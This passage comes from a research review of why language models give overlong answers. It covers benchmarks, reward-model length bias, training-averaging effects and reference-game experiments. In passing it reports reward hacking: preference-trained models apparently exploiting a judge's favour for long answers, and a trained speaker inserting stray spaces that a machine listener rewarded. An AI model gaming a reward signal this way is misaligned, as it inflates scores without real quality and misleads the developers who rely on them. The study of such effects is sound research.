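If $a$ is 76 per cent, a model that breaks the maxim 10 per cent of the time appears to break it 29 per cent of the time, and a true rate of 30 per cent appears as 40 per cent. Both measured rates are well above the true ones and the gap between the models shrinks by about half, but their order is still right.

The ranking of models can be wrong if the judge's errors depend on length. A judge that tends to favour long answers would overlook violations most often in the wordiest model, and collecting more answers would not correct this. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the full analysis with a judge from another model family. In a small test, Gemma and Llama agreed on 73 per cent of verdicts. The researchers also warn that Grice's maxims reflect Western habits of conversation. Elaboration that is polite in one country might count as a violation,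 so they compare models only within countries.

### Long instructions in a building task

Another way to judge length is by whether the message works. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used a game in which three directors each see a different side of a block structure. A builder who sees none of these views follows one director's instruction on each of 20 turns. Language models played all the roles, and each move received a score from 0 to 6 for how well it advanced the structure.

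VanderHoeven and colleagues express Grice's maxims of quantity and manner as a ratio. Its numerator is the number of statements in a message that match the director's private view. Its denominator counts everything in the message plus anything the director still needs to convey:

$$\frac{|\text{said} \cap \text{known}|}{|\text{said} \cup \text{still to convey}|}.$$

If a director has four facts to convey and states only those, the ratio is 4/4. Omitting one makes it 3/4, and adding two statements that aren't part of the director's view makes it 4/6. But repeating two true facts that the builder can already see on the board adds two to both the numerator and the denominator, giving 6/6. False or irrelevant padding therefore lowers the ratio, but repeating true facts does not, even though much verbosity consists of such repetition.

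VanderHoeven and colleagues used word count as a proxy for excess information. Across five director models, a message's length was practically uncorrelated with the score of the resulting move. The correlation was −0.008 with both builders, GPT-4.1-mini and the stronger GPT-5.4-mini.

Their main text nevertheless reports that longer messages from one director, an untuned version of Qwen 3.5 9B, hurt the weaker builder, with a p-value of about 0.007. The detailed results don't support this. For that director, message length had no statistically significant correlation with failed moves (0.105) or with the score (−0.054). Across all five directors, longer messages went with slightly *fewer* failures for the weaker builder. That correlation was −0.074 over 1,346 messages, which by itself would give a p-value of about 0.007.

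VanderHoeven and colleagues rescaled length separately for each director, from its shortest message to its longest, so the pooled correlation can't show whether concise directors do better than wordy ones, and it doesn't establish that length is harmless. With the weaker builder, GPT-5.4-mini's messages ranged from 13 to 41 words and the untuned Qwen model's from 65 to 601. A 41-word message therefore counts as very long for GPT-5.4-mini but would fall below the bottom of the scale for the Qwen model.

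The score also seems hard to predict from any feature of a message. Even the number of details a director got right, out of colour, size and layer, correlated with it at only 0.06 to 0.07. The builders were models too, so a 600-word instruction didn't use up anyone's time or patience. At most, the study suggests that models can find the useful part of a long message, and it gives little evidence about whether people can.

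### What developers say they want

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as an account of how the company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec is evidence of intent, and the measurements show how far behaviour matches it. OpenAI (2025) released a version in October 2025, about three months before YapBench came out. Under its section on length, models should be thorough and informative, take on laborious tasks without complaint, and produce something the user can use immediately, such as a complete email. But they should avoid redundant text because it wastes the user's time and the developer's money.

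Those burdens fall on the reader and the customer, respectively. The document also tells models not to repeat much of the user's request or what they have already told the user. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 repeated whole descriptions back to its partner, though its instructions for the game encouraged confirmation.

Elsewhere the document uses the capital of France as an example. It approves the reply "Paris is the capital of France." and rejects one that begins with the country's location, history and cuisine. By YapBench's method, the approved reply has an excess of 26 characters and the rejected one 198. These give a rough scale for the factual questions:

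| Reply or model | Excess characters |
|---|---|
| Reply that OpenAI approves | 26 |
| GPT-5.2, median | 50 |
| Middle of all 76 models | 127 |
| Reply that OpenAI rejects | 198 |

Of the 76 models, 25 had a median above 198, and none of those were OpenAI's. OpenAI objects to the rejected reply mainly because it lists facts instead of answering directly, so a long reply that opens with "Paris" would be a lesser fault. OpenAI's recent models come close to what the company asked for, at least on simple facts.

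For unclear messages, the ideal answer on YapBench is a brief request for clarification, whereas under OpenAI's guidance a model should usually attempt the task, state its assumptions and invite correction, unless the request is too ambiguous or a wrong guess would cause serious problems. GPT-5.2 responded to "42" by mentioning *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and asking for context if the user meant something else. That counts as surplus on YapBench but is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's advice, so some of GPT-5.2's 190 extra characters in this group may be deliberate.

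OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds advice on using context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The October 2025 passages therefore show what OpenAI wanted shortly before YapBench appeared, and may not be its current rules. OpenAI says its present models don't yet fully reflect the new document, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters.

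The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists needless caveats among the signs of excessive caution. This discourages one common kind of padding, but it doesn't set a target for length.

Companies also let people choose how long answers are. Anthropic added a "Concise" style to the Claude app in November 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a verbosity setting that developers can set to low, medium (the default) or high. These controls fit the finding from reference games that models can be brief when explicitly asked. But they apply to every answer, so a user who turns verbosity down to get one-word facts may also get too short an answer to a question that needs ten pages. YapBench's published scores come from the providers' default settings, so they measure the length of answers when people don't change these controls.

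## How preference training and reinforcement learning lengthen answers

The missing cost can't explain why some models on YapBench are so much wordier than others. The main rival explanation starts from that difference. It holds that models are wordy because post-training rewards long answers, and that the missing cost only leaves this reward unopposed. Suppose the score of an answer is

$$R(y) = Q(y) + a\,N(y),$$

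where $Q$ is its quality, $N$ its length in tokens, and $a$ the amount that each extra token adds at equal quality. If a token also has a price $\lambda$, a useless token changes the training objective by $a - \lambda$. A missing cost means only that $\lambda$ is zero. If $a$ is zero too, a useless token makes no difference, and training has no reason to add it. If $a$ is positive, every useless token raises the score. Journalists on a per-word rate have a reason to pad their articles even though each word takes them effort.

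### How a reward model picks up length

Preference training usually starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. In the standard formula, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is

$$\frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)}+e^{R(y_2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The labels don't include the judges' reasons. If better answers tend to be longer, the network can learn to use length as a clue far more easily than it can learn to tell whether an explanation is correct.

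*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of paired answers with preference labels: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and synthetic pairs of dialogue replies (RLCD). Always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels only 56, 60 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively. Yet the reward models' scores for answers to the same prompt correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The models had learned little from most pairs, and their high-confidence predictions, both right and wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer.

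Reinforcement learning can then amplify a slight preference for longer answers. Developers train the language model to maximise the reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times a measure of its drift from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Suppose a reward model learned nothing from WebGPT except that longer answers win 55.7 per cent of the time. It would score the longer answer $\log(0.557/0.443) = 0.23$ higher. If two answers began equally likely and $\beta$ were 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal model would favour the longer one by about 300 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.12, the odds would be 7 to 1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but tripling $\beta$ did cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120.

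### How much of the reward gain was length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into length bins 20 tokens wide. The reward should rise within each bin if training improves answers beyond making them longer, but if it only makes them longer, the gain comes from answers moving to bins with higher scores. The researchers also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, set above the starting average.

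| Data | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the starting model. Language models judged the answers, so their bias towards length may have inflated both columns, but that bias can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 per cent, while the model trained with the length-only reward won 56 per cent with 118 tokens. Training for length had evidently changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the limit on drift kept the model from simply repeating itself, so it had to fill the space with description.

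Those experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, which are now old and small, but training can lengthen newer models' answers too. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a rescaled reward that discouraged length, the model still improved greatly on the same benchmark and used only 1,178 tokens, so most of the added length was unnecessary.

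*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar problem in building a model for a company's internal use. The team first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and average answer length rose from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's score alone made the problem worse, and the model began adding its own questions and answering them.

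### Reward models that penalise length

Not all reward models favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer of 477 words. A model with no length bias should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues say such efforts can overcorrect.

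In the formula, $a$ was positive for the older model and negative for the newer ones, at least on these questions. This limits the rival explanation, because we can't assume that every current assistant was trained with a reward that favoured length. Correcting for length can also cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty made a small model overconfident.

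Results outside mathematics are less reassuring. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to 100 real chat questions so that the two versions differed mainly in padding. The models they tested preferred the padded version 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The five features' average correlation was 0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. A reward model can therefore favour features that people slightly dislike in isolation. The averages don't show how large the gap was for length alone.

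### Machine judges and the length-controlled win rate

Developers also use language models as judges, to label training pairs and to compare finished models. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best will tend to keep wordier versions if the judge favours length. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, was a popular target. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one it had written itself, and a model's score was its win rate.

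*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily the wording of a prompt could change that score. GPT-4 Turbo tied with itself at 50 per cent, but it scored 22.9 per cent when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the judge would have decided if both answers had been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

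$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(m + \phi\tanh\frac{\Delta N}{s} + d\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $m$ is the model's quality relative to the reference model, and $d$ is its relative strength on instructions of a given difficulty. $\Delta N$ is the difference in length, and $s$ is the typical size of that difference. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. After estimating the terms, they set $\Delta N$ to zero and recompute the win rate.

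For example, let $m$ be −0.4, $\phi$ be 1 and $d$ be zero. An answer longer than the reference by one typical difference wins 59 per cent of the time, since $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76 and $\sigma(0.36)$ is 0.59. An answer of equal length wins 40 per cent of the time, so the model looked better than the reference only because its answers were longer.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9 per cent when told to be concise and 51.6 per cent when told to be detailed. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias.

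Later studies disagree about how strongly judges still favour longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won 74 per cent of decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the models rewrote their summaries to a common length budget, the figure fell to 57 per cent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias of 0.010 or less for all 21 judges it tested on a standard set of chat questions, but cautions against generalising. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, so the task and the measure matter as well as the judge.

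*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates padding from completeness. Most of its five judges favoured longer answers overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five chose the complete one at least 88 per cent of the time.

### Length as information

That last result supports an objection to the idea of length bias, namely that longer answers often win because they contain more. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality a judge perceives into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, measured by the entropy of the text. When they tripled the length of GPT-4's answers by repeating the text, which added no information, the win rate fell below 50 per cent. Long answers full of loosely related details also lost. Answers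 to a request for thorough coverage won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often.

The judge was therefore responding to more than length. But if adding information raises the reward, training still lengthens answers, because information takes words to convey. Some of that information may be more than the reader needs, which makes the answer verbose by Grice's maxim of quantity even if every sentence adds something new. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

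Hu and colleagues also criticise the length-controlled win rate because it differed from people's votes more than the raw rate did. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. The table gives GPT-4's win rates in per cent under three instructions.

| Instruction | People's votes, usual reference | Length-controlled rate | People's votes, reference of similar length |
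|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The length-controlled rate estimates what would happen at equal length, so the last column is a fairer comparison than the first column of votes. The rate differs from the last column by about 6 points on average, and from the first by 16, as they object. The regression still underrates the third instruction, which suggests that it removes some real quality along with the length.

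The same method shows how much of the benefit of DPO depends on length. In three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2, DPO made answers 39 to 45 per cent longer. When Hu and colleagues matched the reference answers for length, 68 to 84 per cent of the gain in win rate remained. That is far more than the 2 per cent on WebGPT, although the WebGPT figure is based on a reward model's own score rather than a judge's win rate. Preference training can therefore improve answers a good deal while also making them longer than the improvement requires.

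### When the penalty for a wrong answer is spread over its tokens

Verifiable-reward training doesn't need a judge, but it can still lengthen answers because of how the training method averages. In GRPO, a common method, the model generates a group of answers to one problem. Each answer receives an advantage $A_i$, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

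Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so the push on each token is

$$\frac{A_i}{N_i}.$$

Dividing an answer's advantage by its length gives each token of a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 a penalty of 0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, the division favours short ones, because each token receives a larger reward.

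The correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a fixed number instead, such as the maximum length, and drops the division by the standard deviation. If the fixed number is 1,000, each token in either wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.001, which adds up to 0.1 for the short answer and 1 for the long one.

Liu and colleagues compared the two rules on competition mathematics, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers got longer under both rules as the reward rose. Under GRPO they tended to keep getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter on test problems without reducing accuracy. Because answers still got somewhat longer under Dr. GRPO, the averaging rule explains only part of the growth.

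They found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although the formula for PPO, an older method, doesn't include it. One was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so averaging may have added to the growth in length they attributed to reward models.

The effect can also shorten answers. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it pushes answers to become shorter when accuracy is high and longer when accuracy is low. The paper describes the overall effect as modest in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance, and stronger in the related method GSPO. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model that lists objects in crowded images was more likely to earn a positive advantage with short outputs early in training, so the division pushed it to list too few objects.

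The alternatives have drawbacks too. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) explains that averaging over all tokens in the group gives more weight to either the right or the wrong answers, whichever are longer. Dr. GRPO makes the training signal noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

Much of the text that this kind of training lengthens is reasoning that comes before the visible answer. The averaging rule therefore explains long reasoning better than it explains three-paragraph answers to simple questions, especially since reasoning had no consistent effect on YapBench scores.

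### Separating a missing cost from a positive reward

In Singhal and colleagues' main experiments, tokens carried no penalty before or after preference training. The missing penalty alone therefore can't explain why WebGPT answers grew from 100 tokens to 230, although it may help explain why nothing limited the growth. It could also have contributed to the initial length of 100 tokens, which came from earlier training.

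In a more direct test, Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the reward for length without penalising tokens. They balanced the preference pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, answers fell from 203 tokens to 148 and beat those from standard training 57 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the lack of a token penalty doesn't by itself make answers grow, though the balanced reward model had a slight bias against length (a correlation of −0.09). On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD it still strongly favoured length. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well another model can reconstruct the instruction from it, and reports no comparable growth in length on tasks with checkable answers.

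Comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with their post-trained versions would show how long answers were before any reward. If both are equally wordy on the same questions, imitation of the training text would be enough to explain the length, but if the base model is much briefer, post-training is the likelier cause. However, base models often continue a question instead of answering it, and Liu and colleagues found that the format of the prompt strongly affected whether they answered at all. Adding sample answers to the prompt would help, but the samples would also set the length of the model's answers.

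Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring probabilities instead of generating text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predict people's responses better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every pair. Researchers could make the same comparison using transcripts of reference games. Hua and Artzi found that two open models favoured repeated descriptions over shortened ones. If the matching base models do the same, the tendency comes from pretraining. If they favour the shortened descriptions, post-training has weakened a human pattern the base models had learned.

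Neither comparison tests whether a model needs a cost per token to develop a shorthand. A reward that is neutral about length gives a model no reason to expand a 58-word description of a tangram or to shorten one that works. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train four copies of one model, with a neutral or a length-favouring reward and with or without a cost per token. They could then measure the length of the copies' first answers and of their descriptions over repeated rounds. If a neutral reward alone makes first answers brief, the length-favouring reward was the main cause of their length. If only the copies with a token cost shorten their descriptions with a partner, the missing cost explains why today's models don't.

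## Training experiments that reward both brevity and being understood

Researchers have already run parts of that experiment by training a speaker with a listener, both with and without a penalty for using more words. The first versions used small neural networks that had never processed human language and had to invent their own code.

### Networks that invent a code

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues paired two recurrent networks, a design that predates today's language models. The speaker received one of 1,000 abstract meanings and sent a string of up to 30 symbols, and the listener tried to recover the meaning from the string. A few meanings came up constantly and most were rare, as with words in a human language. The training rewarded correct guesses regardless of message length.

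In one version, the networks had an alphabet of 40 symbols, one of which ended the message. This allowed $1 + 39 + 39^2 = 1{,}561$ different messages of three symbols or fewer, counting the end symbol, which was more than enough for every meaning. Yet the average message had 29.4 symbols, and the most frequent meanings got the longest messages, the reverse of what Zipf observed in human languages.

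Chaabouni and colleagues looked for the cause in untrained networks. The speakers had no bias towards long messages, and their output matched random typing. But the listeners represented long messages more distinctly, which made them easier to tell apart. The pressure towards length therefore came from the listener, and nothing in the speaker opposed it. In the notation of the previous section, $a$ was positive and $\lambda$ was zero.

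Chaabouni and colleagues cite a 2017 artificial-language experiment by Kanwal and colleagues in which people also preferred longer messages when these took no extra effort, because their partners could tell them apart more easily. This supports the idea that verbosity comes from the missing cost of words more directly than a comparison between people and models, which differ in many other ways.

A fixed penalty per symbol cut the networks' average message to 7.2 symbols and led them to use shorter messages for more frequent meanings. It also made training less reliable, and if the penalty was too high, the networks never learned to communicate.

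*LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) also trained an "impatient" listener, which guessed after every symbol and was rewarded for being right early. The speaker's penalty per symbol rose with accuracy, so that the networks could learn to communicate before they had to keep messages short. The penalty was the accuracy to the 45th power, divided by 10, which is 0.0009 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.064 at 99 per cent.

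The table gives average lengths, weighted by how often each meaning or word occurs.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| No penalty, Chaabouni and colleagues | 29.4 symbols |
| Fixed penalty on the speaker | 7.2 symbols |
| No penalty, Rita and colleagues | 29.9 symbols |
| Rising penalty and impatient listener | 3.8 symbols |
| Common words in four human languages | 3.6 letters |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 symbols |

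Neither change was enough alone. With an impatient listener and no penalty, frequent meanings got shorter messages, but lengths settled at around 20 symbols. With the penalty and an ordinary listener, messages stayed close to the maximum length. An ordinary listener waits for the whole message, and nearly all the useful information was in the last few symbols, so shortening the messages lowered accuracy, which switched off the penalty. The fixed penalty in the earlier study could not switch off, which probably explains why it worked with an ordinary listener.

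*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of this field, describes the absence of Zipf's pattern, in which frequent words are shorter, as a striking mismatch between human and machine languages that disappeared when human-like biases for efficiency were added. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because a language model learns from human text, which already follows the pattern. But it still lacks the habit of shortening its descriptions for a particular partner.

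### The shortest description that works

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, the study by Vaduguru and colleagues that first appeared in October 2025, trained that habit with simulated reference games. Its main speaker was Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model that had gone through pretraining but not post-training. Each game used four similar pictures, either photographs or tangrams, and each picture was the target five times. A turn of the simulation had five steps:

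1. The speaker received the pictures, the target and the history of the game.
2. It generated four alternative descriptions of the target.
3. A listener model guessed the target from each description.
4. The software picked the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and recorded it as better than every longer one and every one that failed.
5. One of the four descriptions, chosen at random, became part of the history, and the game moved on to the next target.

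Suppose the listener understands descriptions of 12, 8 and 5 words but not a 2-word description. The 5-word description is then preferred to each of the other three. Vaduguru and colleagues collected such preference pairs from 500 games with photographs and 400 with tangrams, and trained the speaker on them with a method similar to DPO. They used pairs partly because a single score would have required them to decide how much weight to give length relative to errors.

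The rule still implicitly sets how much reliability training will give up for brevity. Suppose a 3-word label works in 60 per cent of games and an 8-word description always works. The label wins the comparison whenever it works and loses otherwise, so training favours it even though it fails in 40 per cent of games.

The rule only compares descriptions from the same turn, so it never rewards the speaker for using fewer words than in the previous round. If descriptions get shorter over a game, it is because the partners have enough shared history to understand shorter ones. The rational speech act model predicts the same change with a constant penalty per word.

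Vaduguru and colleagues also trained speakers on each part of the reward separately. The success reward ranked any understood description above any misunderstood one, and the brevity reward always ranked the shorter description higher.

| Training | Length over a game | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Success and brevity | Down 41% on photographs, 29% on tangrams | Rose by about 16% and 27% |
| Success only | Up 7% | Better than with both, but with much longer messages |
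| Brevity only | Short messages | Near chance on photographs, lower on tangrams |

The first two rows come from games with human listeners. The researchers tested the brevity-only speaker with model listeners instead, but those listeners chose among four pictures with near-chance accuracy, so its messages were almost certainly useless.

In the human experiment, 65 people played with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Each was a listener in two games, one with the speaker trained on success and brevity and one with a comparison model. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people responded 52 per cent faster to the trained speaker's descriptions of photographs and 35 per cent faster to those of tangrams. In the final round, they also responded faster to this speaker than to the success-only speaker. Timing started when the description appeared, so the response times include reading it and finding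 the picture. They are among the few direct measurements of reader effort in this literature.

Listeners didn't always notice the benefit. In the photograph games, they had no clear preference when asked which speaker was easier or quicker to understand. In the tangram games, they preferred the trained speaker to the model it started from.

The speaker trained on success and brevity dropped details such as "with triangle tail" but otherwise kept its earlier words, so its word novelty rate, which ignores dropped words, was low and falling. The speaker trained only on success also had a low rate, but it repeated whole messages. An ordinary post-trained version of Gemma kept introducing new words, and its messages didn't get shorter.

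Three details limit how far these results generalise. A second model, Pixtral 12B, cut its descriptions of photographs by only 13 per cent, from 9.0 words to 7.7. In the tangram games, when the software always picked the most probable token, all the Gemma speakers kept repeating the same description, so the researchers had to use random sampling. The training evidently hadn't removed the tendency to repeat earlier text. In the comparison games, 9 of 30 human speakers with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams didn't develop a shorthand either. They kept changing their descriptions, and their listeners took longer to respond.

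### Learning shorthand from television scripts

A model can also learn to shorten references without a penalty for using more words. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from 2,000 television scripts, in which characters often mention something in full and then refer to it more briefly. In one script, "the Seattle Christmas parade" later becomes "the parade".

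They made two kinds of preference pair from each such chain. About 11,000 pairs favored the short form for a repeated mention, and about 10,000 favored the long form for a first mention, so that the model wouldn't use "the parade" with someone who had never heard of it. The model also learned to generate a special token before any repeated mention, to distinguish it from a first mention.

Hua and colleagues then tested the models on a word game they had not trained on. The speaker had to describe one of four related household items, such as a dustpan, to a listener, GPT-4o-mini, without using any of the four names. Each item came up six times.

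| Speaker | Characters, first round | Characters, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 42.1 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 48.4 | 41.6 |
| People | – | 17.3 |

The models shortened their messages by 26 and 14 per cent, and their accuracy rose over the game. People ended with far shorter messages, although this result excludes the 35.5 per cent of participants who kept changing their wording. The researchers think many of these participants misread the instructions as requiring a new description each time.

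When Hua and colleagues trained the models only to imitate the preferred text, the models copied their first description in every round. They apparently needed the contrast with a rejected long form to learn not to repeat that description.

Hua and colleagues also prompted untrained models with the instruction that every token had a cost and that a shorter message was better if it was sufficient. Messages barely got shorter from the first round to the last. Describing a length penalty in a prompt therefore doesn't have the same effect as including one in the training reward, probably because nothing happens to the model when it doesn't follow the instruction.

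### Rewarding the words that guide a listener's eyes

A listener's click on the right picture shows that a description worked, but not which of its words were necessary. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) used eye movements to assign credit to individual words. They trained one model on almost 17,000 recorded gaze paths to predict where people look as they hear a description. A second model, Molmo 7B, described objects in photographs and received a reward based on the predicted gaze.

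In one version, the reward for word $t$ was

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1}-d_t}{d_0},$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the gaze and the target after that word, and $d_0$ is the distance at the start. Suppose the gaze starts 100 pixels from a man in a photograph. If "man" brings it to 60 pixels and "in pink shirt" brings it to zero, those words earn 0.4 and 0.6. Adding "with short brown hair, looking left" earns nothing, since the listener is already looking at him.

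Human listeners then heard the descriptions and clicked on the object they thought was the target.

| Speaker | Words | Correct | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Reward for moving the gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |
| Reward if the gaze ever reaches the target | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Reward for success only | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |

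The drop to 4.0 words and the rise to 80.0 per cent, which the paper's abstract gives together, come from different speakers. The one that used 4.0 words was about as accurate as the original model. In one author's check of 50 examples, it had removed most of the unnecessary words but was more often ambiguous. For a bowl of sauce, it generated only "Bottom-left", where a person had written "bowl on bottom left". People were briefer and far more accurate, so they evidently chose better words.

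The speaker trained on success alone again learned to produce longer messages, as in the picture games of Vaduguru and colleagues. In a variant that rewarded every word if the listener found the target at any point, messages reached 24.4 words. Extra words give the listener more chances to find the target, and neither reward penalized them.

In a supplementary test, Wright and Suhr retrained the success-only speaker with one change, a penalty of 0.05 per token. With a machine listener, its descriptions fell from 19.7 words to 9.5, while accuracy fell only from 61.9 per cent to 61.1. The penalised speaker scored nearly as well as the best gaze-trained speaker on the researchers' combined measure of length and accuracy, so most of the shortening doesn't require gaze data.

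Machine listeners can also reward behaviour that doesn't help people. One speaker learned to insert extra spaces in more than half of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word, which disrupted the speech software in the human test. When Wright and Suhr removed the limit on drift from the starting model, another speaker's descriptions shrank to one or two tokens. The gains did not carry over cleanly to two other models trained with the same settings.

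### How much the experiments establish about cause

In the study by Vaduguru and colleagues, models developed a shorthand when they were trained to be understood in few words, but not when they were trained only to be understood. Both versions started from the same model and played the same games, so the comparison is good evidence that a preference for brevity can produce the human pattern and that a desire to avoid misunderstanding isn't enough by itself. It also shows that the models already had the necessary ability, because no one gave them examples of people shortening a description.

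A longer description is often slightly more likely to succeed, so training that rewards only success tends to preserve the extra length. The lack of a penalty for length therefore explains more about why models stay verbose than about why some assistants start out much more verbose than others.

However, models can also learn brevity without being rewarded for it. Hua and colleagues got models to shorten references by training them on human dialogue, and they point out that the models learned the pattern in the data and have no awareness of the effort that communication takes. Wright and Suhr found something similar for first descriptions. After training on about 88 human descriptions, 1 per cent of their collection, Molmo used an average of 3.3 words per description and was more accurate with a machine listener than any gaze-trained speaker. Two of the four test sets came from the same collection,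 which probably helped. Still, imitation alone can evidently teach brevity, so today's assistants may lack a shorthand partly because their training includes few examples of one.

The experiments also don't show whose effort matters, the speaker's or the listener's. Vaduguru and colleagues penalize each word because short messages are easier to produce or easier to understand, but they use one word count for both. Of the studies here, only Rita and colleagues varied the penalties for speaker and listener separately, and their networks were too simple to settle the question for people or language models.

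None of these experiments combined a length penalty with a reward model that favours length. Hua and colleagues ran their training after the models' ordinary post-training and leave combining the two to future work. On a broad test of abilities, their Gemma model gained 0.2 points and their Llama model lost 0.8, so the separate training did little harm.

### From picture games to open conversation

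Reference games make this kind of training easy because the same few items recur and each turn ends with a click that is right or wrong. In most conversations, topics change and nobody checks whether the user has understood.

Hua and colleagues also tested the trained Gemma in a more practical setting, using 481 exchanges in which an assistant answers questions from a document on subjects such as social security and vehicle registration. The model had to complete an answer that referred to something already mentioned. Its reference was more concise than the original model's in 121 cases and less concise in 45, and most of the rest were ties. So the habit carried over from television scripts. But the judge, GPT-4o, compared only the conciseness of the references, and an answer with concise references can still be much longer than necessary.

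In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) applied a similar reward to whole conversations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with simulated users on document writing, coding and mathematics. The reward combined success at the task, a penalty for the tokens the user had to read and write, and a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. It also accounted for how each reply would affect the next few turns.

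| Task | Tokens before | Tokens after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,490 | 2,000 | 32.2 | 36.8 |
| Coding | 1,590 | 1,310 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics | 3,400 | 2,370 | 11.0 | 16.5 |

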